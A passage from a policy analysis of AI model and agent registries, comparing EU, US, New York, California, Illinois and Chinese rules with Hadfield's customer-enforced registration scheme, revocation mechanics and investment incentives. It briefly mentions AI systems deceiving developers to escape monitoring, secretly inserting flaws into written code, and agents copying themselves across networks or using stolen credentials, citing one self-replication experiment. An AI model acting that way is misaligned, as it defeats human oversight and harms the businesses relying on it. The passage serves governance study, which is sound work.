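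The Act also creates a database of high-risk systems, which it defines by their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Suppliers must enter these systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their own use of them. The public can see most of the database, but not entries on policing, migration and border control. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these uses until December 2027 at the latest, so nobody has much experience of them yet.

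If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is not in the database, it may not use the system and must tell the supplier or distributor. This rule is important for Hadfield's proposal.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences). The reports covered training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.

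Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, though in practice it would take longer because no cluster runs at its maximum. Officials could therefore have known about both the clusters and the models before the models were released. The reports went to the government in confidence, and wilful failure to supply information under the statute is a crime.

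President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reports. The order shows that the federal government could demand this information under existing law. However, such a system is of little use as permanent infrastructure if the next president can abolish it alone.

### New York's RAISE Act

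New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a statute, so a change of governor will not end it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

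The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) imposes a registration duty on large frontier developers. From 1 January 2027, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Under the Act, a frontier developer is large if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

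The revenue test applies with a delay. A company that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 does not have to register until January 2028, no matter how capable a model it trains before then. A laboratory that sells nothing never has to register. Both still have to tell the state about serious incidents and publish a short report when they release a frontier model, but the Act's fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers.

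Lawyers differ slightly on whether New York's RAISE Act covers companies that adapt someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on another's model falls outside the definition of a frontier developer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* agrees about companies that buy or use a model, but advises those that fine-tune or substantially modify one to look more closely at whether they are covered. It also suggests that every developer record its compute, revenue and connections to New York in a memorandum, which the Act doesn't require anyone to send to the state.

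#### What the state receives

A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. Its portal opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The disclosure statement contains:

- the company's names, its head office and any offices in New York;
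- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds 5% or more, or did in the past five years;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or the model gets a new owner. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

New York's statement is almost the reverse of the form that McKernon and colleagues proposed. It must give details of ownership, which they left optional, but the statute does not require it to name any models or give their size, compute or training data, so it is close to an ordinary company registration.

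DIGIT will learn more from the Act's other duties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every quarter it must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, which current guidance says is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. These summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and only authorised staff may read them, although DIGIT can pass them to other government bodies. They give New York some information about models that never reach the market, which Hadfield's registry would leave out.

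Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under that heading. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring qualifies even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

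DIGIT is very new. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, had been appointed deputy director. A research centre at Binghamton University is to help the office by evaluating advanced systems and reviewing companies' frameworks. The Paypers puts the centre's backing at $55 million in donations and capital. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

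#### What happens to a company that does not register

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine an unregistered company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also collect the company's unpaid share of the office's costs, so a company can't avoid those costs by staying off the register. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in fines, which is 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that has to register and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. McKernon and colleagues recommended fining companies a percentage of turnover, and a 1% fine would be at least $5 million for any company that has to register.

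The attorney general's larger penalties might also apply, because they cover a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a document the Act requires, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. National Law Review treats the two sets of penalties as distinct. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against companies that don't register.

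The Act provides only monetary penalties. Operating without a current statement is unlawful, but DIGIT has no express power to reject a complete statement, cancel one, or order a model off the market. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, and New York's attorney general has a general power to ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally. A judge could conceivably order an unregistered developer to stop operating in the state until it files. That order would enforce only the filing requirement, and the state would have no similar route against a registered developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

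The clause that sets the daily fine is loosely drafted. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, but the Act doesn't define "large frontier model" or "operate". Read alone, the clause might cover a business that runs an unregistered developer's open weights on its own servers. It probably doesn't, because the clause refers to disclosures "required by this section", and the section requires them only from large frontier developers.

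### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the RAISE Act, and uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, none of which is registration. Large developers publish a safety framework and send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. All frontier developers publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at immediate risk), set up channels for whistleblowers, and tell staff about their rights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

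Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The Paypers describes requirements similar to California's, plus independent audits. The audits start in 2028 and will be annual according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Neither The Paypers nor Tam mentions a duty to register.

New York's register may not make the state better informed than California or Illinois. California already receives quarterly reports from large developers, so it knows who they are without a separate list. An Illinois auditor may discover that a company has ignored its own framework, which a New York official would not learn from a disclosure statement. California also protects the employees most likely to know about a false report, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. New York adds a public list, a record of ownership, and a legal condition for operating that the legislature could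 later tighten.

### How the registers compare with Hadfield's

The table sets out the features that matter most for a comparison with Hadfield's design.

| Register | What it lists | When the filing is due | Main sanction for not filing | Duty on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | Services offered to the public, and apps that call them | Before public launch, in practice | Suspension of the service | Indirect, for companies that build apps |
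| EU, systemic-risk models | Models | Within two weeks of meeting the test, or of knowing they will | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
| EU, high-risk database | Systems, by use | Before sale | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Public authorities only |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Planned and current training, and computing clusters | During development | Criminal penalties | None |
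| New York, RAISE Act | Companies | Before developing, deploying or operating in the state | $1,000 a day | None |

None of these laws makes it unlawful for customers in general to buy or use an unregistered model. The EU's high-risk database comes closest. A city government choosing software to decide who gets housing benefit may not use a product that it finds missing from the database, but a bank choosing software to score loan applicants is under no such rule, although the Act treats both uses as high-risk. The rule also applies only to the finished product, so it would not stop the city from using one built on a general-purpose model whose developer had never notified the Commission.

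China gets some of the same effect through the companies that build applications. The local procedure covers apps that call a model already on file, and the developer must display that model's number. An app company that picks an unfiled model can't use this procedure, so it has a commercial reason to check before it buys. This is close to Hadfield's idea of enforcement through customers, although an ordinary user of the app breaks no rule. China can also withdraw an algorithm filing that a company obtained with false documents, which matches the limited form of deregistration in the 2023 article.

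The Chinese register is also the best available evidence that a government can run such a system at scale. It lists 1,245 services, far more than a frontier registry would need to, which partly addresses the doubts of Guha and colleagues about administrative capacity. It is weaker evidence about safety, because officials mainly check whether a service produces forbidden content, which is much easier to test than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

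The EU's notification duty is the closest match to the information side of Hadfield's proposal, because it applies to each model, reaches developers during training and gives officials access to technical documents. New York's register is a weaker match because it lists companies, not models, so buyers cannot use it to check whether a model is approved and officials cannot remove a single model from it. Without new legislation, DIGIT could probably ask each company to list its models and their training compute, since the Act says that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and lets DIGIT adopt further reporting rules. A duty on buyers to verify models would almost certainly need a new statute, because DIGIT may make rules only to implement the Act, and the Act's duties fall on developers.

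## How cancelling a registration would stop a system's use

New York can fine a developer for failing to register, but the fine doesn't stop anyone from using the developer's model. Under Hadfield's scheme, customers who used that model would also be breaking the law.

### From a suspended entry to lost customers

The statute that Hadfield described in the 2023 talk would forbid selling, buying or even giving away an unregistered model. It would work in four steps:

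1. A customer checks that a model is registered before buying access, and keeps checking while using it.
2. Officials learn of a serious danger. In the example Hadfield gave in 2026, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet tested for.
3. The registry suspends the models concerned and marks them as suspended on a public list.
4. The developer must stop selling access, and cloud companies must stop running the model for others. Customers' software finds the suspension and stops sending queries. Banks stop financing the developer.

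A developer that serves a model from its own machines and obeys the law can end all use at once, so an order to the developer would work just as well. The duty on customers matters when the developer defies the order, is based abroad, or has let other companies run the model.

Hadfield calls this distributed enforcement. For example, employers rather than officials check each new employee's visa, because employers face a penalty if they don't. She thinks people despair of controlling AI because they imagine that a government makes a rule and then sends out the police. McKernon and colleagues add that a tax authority can enforce only as much as its budget for auditors allows, while a duty on buyers needs much less public money.

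The scheme can still work if many individual buyers fail to check the registry, but all buyers rely on the same list. If officials leave a dangerous model on it, through error or under political pressure, every buyer who checks will find that the model is still registered.

Officials may also hesitate to use the power. Hadfield's example in the talk was the New York fraud case against Donald Trump, in which his companies could have lost their business certificates. The judge ordered the cancellation in September 2023 but withdrew the order in February 2024 and relied on outside supervision of the companies instead. Officials may be just as reluctant to deregister a model that thousands of businesses use.

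McKernon and colleagues propose fining customers who don't check whether a model is registered. Individuals would pay small sums, while large organisations could pay a substantial percentage of annual turnover for a major breach. The duty to check could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give customers time to learn the rules. Large customers would probably also ask developers to guarantee in the contract that a model is registered or doesn't need to be.

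That last guarantee matters because customers can't see how much compute a model took to train, so they can't tell whether an unlisted model is illegal or just too small to need registering. A cautious compliance department could refuse every unlisted model, including thousands that never had to register. The registry could prevent this by letting developers of smaller models file a short declaration of exemption, though it would then have far more entries to manage.

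### Checking a model's status

McKernon and colleagues would give each model in the public database a unique identifier, like the approval numbers the FDA gives medical devices. A purchasing officer could look up the number before signing a contract. Developers' digital certificates would work like the ones that make a browser show a padlock next to a web address. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status each time it calls the model's API.

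A certificate is a short file with a digital signature that only the issuer can produce but anyone can verify. The signature remains mathematically valid even if the issuer cancels the certificate, so software has to check for cancellation separately. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), a paper on certificate systems, describes two ways to do this. The issuer can publish a signed list of cancelled certificates for software to download, or run a server that returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" when software queries a particular certificate. The server's responses are more current, but the software has to be online to get them. Issuers typically update the lists only every 24 to 72 hours, according to *zk-X509* (2026), which proposes a digital identity system.

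Neither method has worked well on the web. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), a study of what happens to certificates when websites change hosts, describes cancellation as rarely effective. Most browsers connect anyway if the server doesn't respond, so someone who can block the response can keep using a cancelled certificate.

Mozilla's *CRLite* describes other drawbacks of live checks. In the Firefox browser, they delayed connections by 100 milliseconds at the median and revealed to the certificate's issuer which site a person was about to visit. Google's Chrome uses a daily list instead, but the list covers only about 35,000 of some four million cancelled certificates, or 1%. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all of them and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla says no other browser does this.

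Checking a model's registration would be technically easier than checking a website's certificate. A browser may encounter any of millions of certificates, but ten developers with three families of models each would need only 30 full entries. Customers could download the whole list in a moment instead of asking the registry about every call. At 100 milliseconds per check, a program that calls a model 10,000 times would otherwise spend about 17 minutes waiting for answers. Downloading the list would also keep the registry from learning how much each company uses each model.

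Even with a short list, customers' software needs a rule for when it can't reach the registry. If the software keeps using the model, anyone who can knock the registry offline can keep a suspended model in use. If it stops, a fault at the registry halts every registered model in the country. As a compromise, the registry could sign each model's status with an expiry time, after which the software must get a new status or stop using the model. With a six-hour limit, complying software would stop using a suspended model within six hours, but a registry fault that lasted six hours would also stop all the other models.

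Another weakness of certificates is that they identify the company answering a query but not the model that produced the answer. Hadfield points out that outsiders who test a model through an API can't easily tell whether the developer has since changed it, or which model received a particular prompt. A dishonest developer could therefore run a suspended model under the identifier of a registered one. An inspector with access to the servers might discover this, but a customer running a routine check would not.

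### How fast use would fall

Suppose a developer ignores a suspension and keeps its model running. Suppose also that 95% of the model's use passes through customers who check, that each status lasts six hours, and that customers' renewals are spread evenly over those six hours. Three hours after the suspension, half of the checking customers have stopped, and 52.5% of normal use continues. After six hours they have all stopped, and 5% continues.

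If *c* is the share of use that passes through customers who check, and a status lasts *v* hours, then *t* hours after the suspension:

share of use remaining = (1 − c) + c × (1 − t/v)

Once *t* reaches *v*, the second term is zero and the share stays at 1 − c. The table shows what happens if fewer customers check or a status lasts a whole day. The last column gives total use in the first week after the suspension, which would normally be 168 hours.

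| Use through customers who check | How long a status lasts | Use remaining after 6 hours | Use remaining after 24 hours | First week's use, in hours of normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 hours | 5% | 5% | 11.3 |
| 95% | 24 hours | 76% | 5% | 19.8 |
| 70% | 6 hours | 30% | 30% | 52.5 |
| 70% | 24 hours | 83% | 30% | 58.8 |

How long a registration status lasts matters a great deal in an emergency of a few hours, but over a week the share of customers who check it matters much more. Raising that share from 70% to 95% prevents about 40 hours of normal use, while shortening the status from a day to six hours prevents only six to nine hours.

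This calculation unrealistically treats all use as equally dangerous. People who want to misuse a model have the least reason to check its registration, so they would probably make up a large part of the remaining 5%. A suspension would work best against dangers that arise in ordinary use, such as a model that secretly puts flaws in the software it writes for honest companies. The suspension would also disrupt services those companies have built on the model.

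### Evidence from employment and bank checks

Hadfield models her proposal on two existing duties, employers' checks on new staff and know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those banks make. Studies of both have had mixed results.

E-Verify is a US government website that compares a new employee's details with federal records. Federal law requires all employers to inspect documents but leaves E-Verify optional for most private employers. The research firm Westat evaluated E-Verify for the Department of Homeland Security in 2009, using transaction records, a survey of employers and interviews with workers. Westat estimated that the system wrongly cleared about 54% of the unauthorised workers whom employers checked, with a plausible range of 37 to 64%. The main reason was identity fraud, in which a worker gave the details of someone who was allowed to work and the system confirmed that those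 details were valid.

Even an unreliable check can have a large effect if people need what it controls. In 2008, Arizona required employers to check workers through E-Verify and let courts suspend or revoke the business licences of those who knowingly hired unauthorised workers. Sarah Bohn, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael compared Arizona with a weighted combination of other states whose populations had previously followed a similar path. They estimated that the law reduced the number of Hispanic non-citizens in the state, many of them unauthorised, by about 17%, and found that some workers moved into self-employment, where no employer would check them.

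The best-known experiment on customer checks is *Global Shell Games* (2012), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. It tested firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify their clients, much as banks do. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for companies whose owners nobody could trace. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Firms were no more likely to comply when the email mentioned the rules and the penalties for breaking them. They were much less likely to ask for certified documents when the supposed client offered to pay extra for secrecy.

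If E-Verify's error rate applied to the example above, 95% of use would pass through customers who check, but 54% of their checks would wrongly clear the model. About 56% of use would then continue. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a worker can borrow any of millions of identities, while there are only a few dozen frontier models and their customers know them well. *Global Shell Games* is more worrying for Hadfield's scheme, because it suggests that many firms don't check when they want the business and expect no consequences. Regulators would have to test buyers regularly and fine the ones that fail.

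Companies may also refuse to deal with lawful businesses. In a 2026 essay on AI agents, James Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department began pressuring banks in 2013 to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other legal businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate firms. Broughel thinks the government may enforce rules through intermediaries if it does so openly, under a law that targets conduct no one defends. A statutory registry with a public list would at least be open, but a cloud company might drop a model as soon as it heard that officials were investigating the model.

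### Copies that people have already downloaded

A registry can keep an unregistered model off law-abiding download sites but can do much less about open weights that people downloaded while the model was still registered. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, gives the example of GPT-4Chan, a model that its maker trained to imitate the hate speech on the forum 4chan. Hugging Face eventually removed the model, but users had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still freely available elsewhere.

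Harris, who used to work at Meta, would therefore focus on controls before release. He would require developers to register all models above a threshold, including existing ones, and ban anyone from distributing those left unregistered. He would also pause new open releases until developers had met safety requirements and made their safeguards hard to remove.

Suspending an open model would still have some effect. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so running it requires at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it from a cloud company, which could refuse to run a suspended model. But people can run smaller models on their own computers. One of Harris's students took 15 minutes to install a version of Meta's Llama 2, with its safety features removed, on a laptop.

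A cloud company also has to recognise the model. It could compare the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents, with one in the registry. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a customer could train the model slightly further, give it a new name and upload it again. The company would then have to examine the weights or test how the model behaves, which some customers' contracts might not allow.

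Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own internal work should have to check that the model is registered. She says the answer depends on the risks, and that open models were not at the frontier because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. Open models have since overtaken GPT-4, so this is no longer a good reason to postpone the question. If the law exempted internal use, a company could keep running a suspended model on its own servers indefinitely.

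### Consumers, black markets and foreign developers

McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. They would rely on companies that make phones, search engines and other software to check the models they build into their products. Hadfield's 2026 version likewise penalises only commercial buyers. This protects people who get AI through a law-abiding supplier, but people can still go straight to the website of a developer that ignores the suspension unless the government also blocks the site.

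Hadfield accepts that black markets would appear, but argues that a registration law would at least give the police an offence to investigate. They have none now, because using a frontier model is legal. Her argument is more convincing for a business that serves a frontier model to many customers, since it needs a lot of hardware and a way to take payments, than for a small group that runs a stolen or downloaded copy for its own purposes.

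When an audience member asked whether the scheme could stop AI in China too, Hadfield said that a foreign developer would have to register in every country where it wanted to sell, because customers there could not lawfully buy an unregistered model. A government wouldn't need any power over the developer itself. She compared this to the rules that countries already apply to imported products.

The threat of deregistration is strongest against a developer that depends on foreign customers. If the United States deregistered a Chinese model, American companies would have to stop using it, but its use in China could continue. A foreign company could also write software with a deregistered model and export the software. Hadfield said that governments would probably need a separate rule for products built on models. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a finished program may contain no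 trace of the model that helped write it.

### Registering AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, for example by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed testing agents by giving one $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might hire people, buy stock and set prices. Hadfield asks whom a supplier could sue if the agent broke a contract. The supplier would most naturally sue the person who gave the agent its instruction, but may have no way to find out who that is.

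In Hadfield's scheme, the law would require AI agents to have a public, durable and traceable identity. The register would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. If legislators decided that agents should be able to own property, sue and be sued, the register would also record their assets and obligations. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law or whose training didn't meet the required standards. An agent that lost its registration might keep running, but it would lose most of its economic value.

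*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a technical design for a directory of agents, shows how software could make such a check. The software looks up who issued the agent's certificate and rejects the certificate if the issuer has revoked it. It then checks the issuer's own certificate in the same way, and continues up the chain until it reaches an authority it trusts.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register with three tiers:

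- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that courts and officials can see that it exists.
- Standard registration records set facts about the agent and gives its owner legal protections, such as limited liability. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the facts include its function, who is responsible for it and what data it may use.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money available to pay claims, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes in a form that both people and software can read.

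Hadfield relies on a legal duty, while Werbach relies mainly on incentives. Under Werbach's proposal, owners would register to get the legal protections, and insurers would use the records to price cover, which would encourage more owners to register. He therefore expects the system to sustain itself without government mandates. He would run it on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Hadfield wants a public register because a private one can bind only its members, and the people an agent harms may not be members.

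Werbach's scheme is better suited to compensating people, because the bond provides money even if the owner has none. Hadfield's would be better at stopping an agent, because other businesses would break the law by dealing with it once its registration had ended. Werbach's incentives are also weakest for the owners who matter most, since someone planning a fraud has little use for limited liability or insurance.

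Hadfield has since helped to develop a voluntary scheme too. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 specialists that August. An agent would carry a code that works like a licence plate, which means little by itself but lets others trace the responsible person through a third-party registry. Businesses could ignore the code, confirm that it exists, or ask for more information before a risky transaction. The scheme needs no new law, so companies could start using it soon. But revoking an agent's registration would stop it only at businesses that chose to check the code.

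The same proposal could help officials enforce the suspension of a model. One model can power millions of agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want each agent's profile to list the models it uses, so a bank could refuse any agent that ran on a suspended model, even if the agent's own registration was still valid.

Blycha and colleagues describe revocation in the most detail. In their design, a central system directly notifies the software of everyone who deals with the agent. If the message doesn't arrive, the agent's credential still expires at a set time, much like the six-hour status above. Any agents that it created with credentials derived from its own also lose their authority. Under common law, a company may still be bound by a deal that its agent makes after losing its authority, if the other side didn't know about the revocation. The design addresses this by letting the two sides agree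 in advance that an entry in the system counts as notice, but only legislation could extend this to parties who haven't agreed.

Unregistered agents are the hardest to control. The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, whose essay Broughel discusses, compare them to ships without a flag, which any port may turn away. An agent with no known owner still has to buy computing power and move money, so the law can act on the companies that provide those services. But as Cowen and Pearson admit, the agent may use private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency instead. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu consider cryptocurrency especially dangerous because nobody has to prove their identity to use it. They think that extending know-your-customer (KYC) rules across the economy would be burdensome and hard to do well, and suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless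 a human explicitly tells them to use it.

An agent that copies itself onto other people's machines might not need to buy anything. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four out of five trials, although the researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into. Businesses that check registrations could refuse to deal with such copies, but revoking a registration would not shut them down.

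## How market access shapes investment and compliance

Cancelling a registration takes an existing model off the market. Hadfield also expects the threat of cancellation to affect which models developers build, because they or their investors hope to recover the cost of each one from customers.

### From sales to investment

Hadfield made this argument in the 2023 talk, in four steps:

1. Private companies competing for customers build frontier AI.
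2. How much they invest depends on how much they expect to sell.
3. The law controls who may sell in a market.
4. A law that threatens sales therefore reduces investment, which slows development.

Her example was OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and moved to a capped-profit structure because it needed large private investments. She said scientific curiosity alone could not fund the computing. She limited the argument to cases where companies build the models. If only governments could afford to build them, as with nuclear technology, the natural tool would be agreements between states.

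### What the revenue and funding figures support

The best public figures come from Anthropic, which in November 2026 became the first frontier developer to sell shares on a stock exchange. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Over the same period, its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. So investors were covering much of the computing cost in 2025, in the hope of later sales, but by 2026 customers were paying for it.

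By 30 September, Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 11 times its annualised revenue at the end of October, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts at $81 billion. Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends mostly on how much customers use the models, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

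In early October, prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. This supports Hadfield's claim that investment follows expected sales.

Two events in 2026 showed that a government can take customers away from a developer. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers until the department relented (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue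 still rose 47% in the third quarter, so a ban that covers one group of buyers can work within that group and barely slow the developer.

There is much less evidence that a threat to sales reduces investment. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares one forecaster's estimates from before and after the June order. The median forecast for Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing went from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, a rise the forecaster attributes to another company's listing. The low end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing before late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. After the department lifted the order, the low end recovered to about $720 billion.

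These are forecasts, not market prices, but later events point the same way. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow. Some investors also feared a crackdown by the next Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. They still paid $83 a share, above the original range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at that price. This is weak evidence against Hadfield, because the June order was short and didn't affect the models behind Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product. Investors may have thought a lasting ban unlikely.

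The threat of losing market access has less force against a developer that has already raised large sums. At the end of June, Anthropic still held about $131 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter. At that rate the reserve would last more than six years, though Anthropic's commitments will soon require much more. A developer in this position could lose its sales and still finish the model it was training. The threat would mainly affect how much it could raise and commit for later models.

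### What a risk of cancellation does to a system's value

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system earns *R* a year after running costs, investors want a yearly return of *r*, and each year there is a chance *h* that the system permanently loses its registration and earns nothing more. Then:

value of the system = R / (r + h)

Money expected in the future is worth less today because investors have to wait for it, which reduces its value at rate *r*, and because the registration may be cancelled by then, which reduces it at rate *h*. Adding up the reduced values for all future years gives the formula. A risk of cancellation therefore works like a higher interest rate.

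Let *R* be $3 billion and the discount rate *r* be 10%, and suppose the system costs $15 billion to build. The figures are illustrative, but the discount rate is at least plausible, since thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%.

| Yearly chance of losing registration | Value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| 2% | $25 billion | $10 billion |
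| 10% | $15 billion | $0 |
| 20% | $10 billion | −$5 billion |

Investors would fund the system only if the yearly risk were below 10%.

Now suppose safe systems face a 2% risk and unsafe ones 20%. A safe system is then worth $25 billion and an unsafe one $10 billion, which is less than it costs to build. The developer would spend up to $10 billion extra to make the system safe, since the alternative is to build nothing.

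That incentive would counter market pressure to invest too little in safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects, and the market for general-purpose AI has all of these features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Under a registry, that rival would at least run a higher risk of losing market access.

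*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a related result with a more detailed model, in which one AI provider sells to several competing firms. The provider may underinvest in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. The model covers ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

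The incentive depends on whether officials can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If they can't, and every system faces the average risk of 11%, each is worth about $14.3 billion. Developers then build neither kind and gain nothing from safety work. This is a serious problem while tests for dangerous abilities remain immature.

The model also assumes that a system would earn the same amount every year forever, but rivals and successors overtake frontier models quickly. Suppose earnings start at $18 billion a year and shrink at a rate of 50% a year. The value without any risk of cancellation is again $30 billion (18 divided by 0.6), but a 20% risk now reduces it only to $22.5 billion (18 divided by 0.8), well above the cost. A developer that expects to earn most of its money in the first year or two is less deterred by the possibility that an official will act in the fifth. To deter it, officials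 would have to be able to act within months of release, or to refuse registration to successors with the same fault.

### Value outside the register

Return to the system that earns $3 billion a year, and suppose that half its value comes from the developer's own use or from countries without a registry. Only the other half is at risk:

value = 1.5 / (0.1 + h) + 1.5 / 0.1

At *h* = 20%, an unsafe system is worth $5 billion plus $15 billion, or $20 billion, so the developer still builds it. Making it safe would raise its value to $27.5 billion, so the reward for safety falls from $15 billion to $7.5 billion. With a 20% risk, the system covers its cost if at least a quarter of its value is out of reach.

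Internal use of AI may already matter a great deal at some companies. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Khaleej Times reports that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to buy less from it while building more AI of its own. A registry that requires registration only when a model is sold doesn't cover a model that Meta builds for its own staff.

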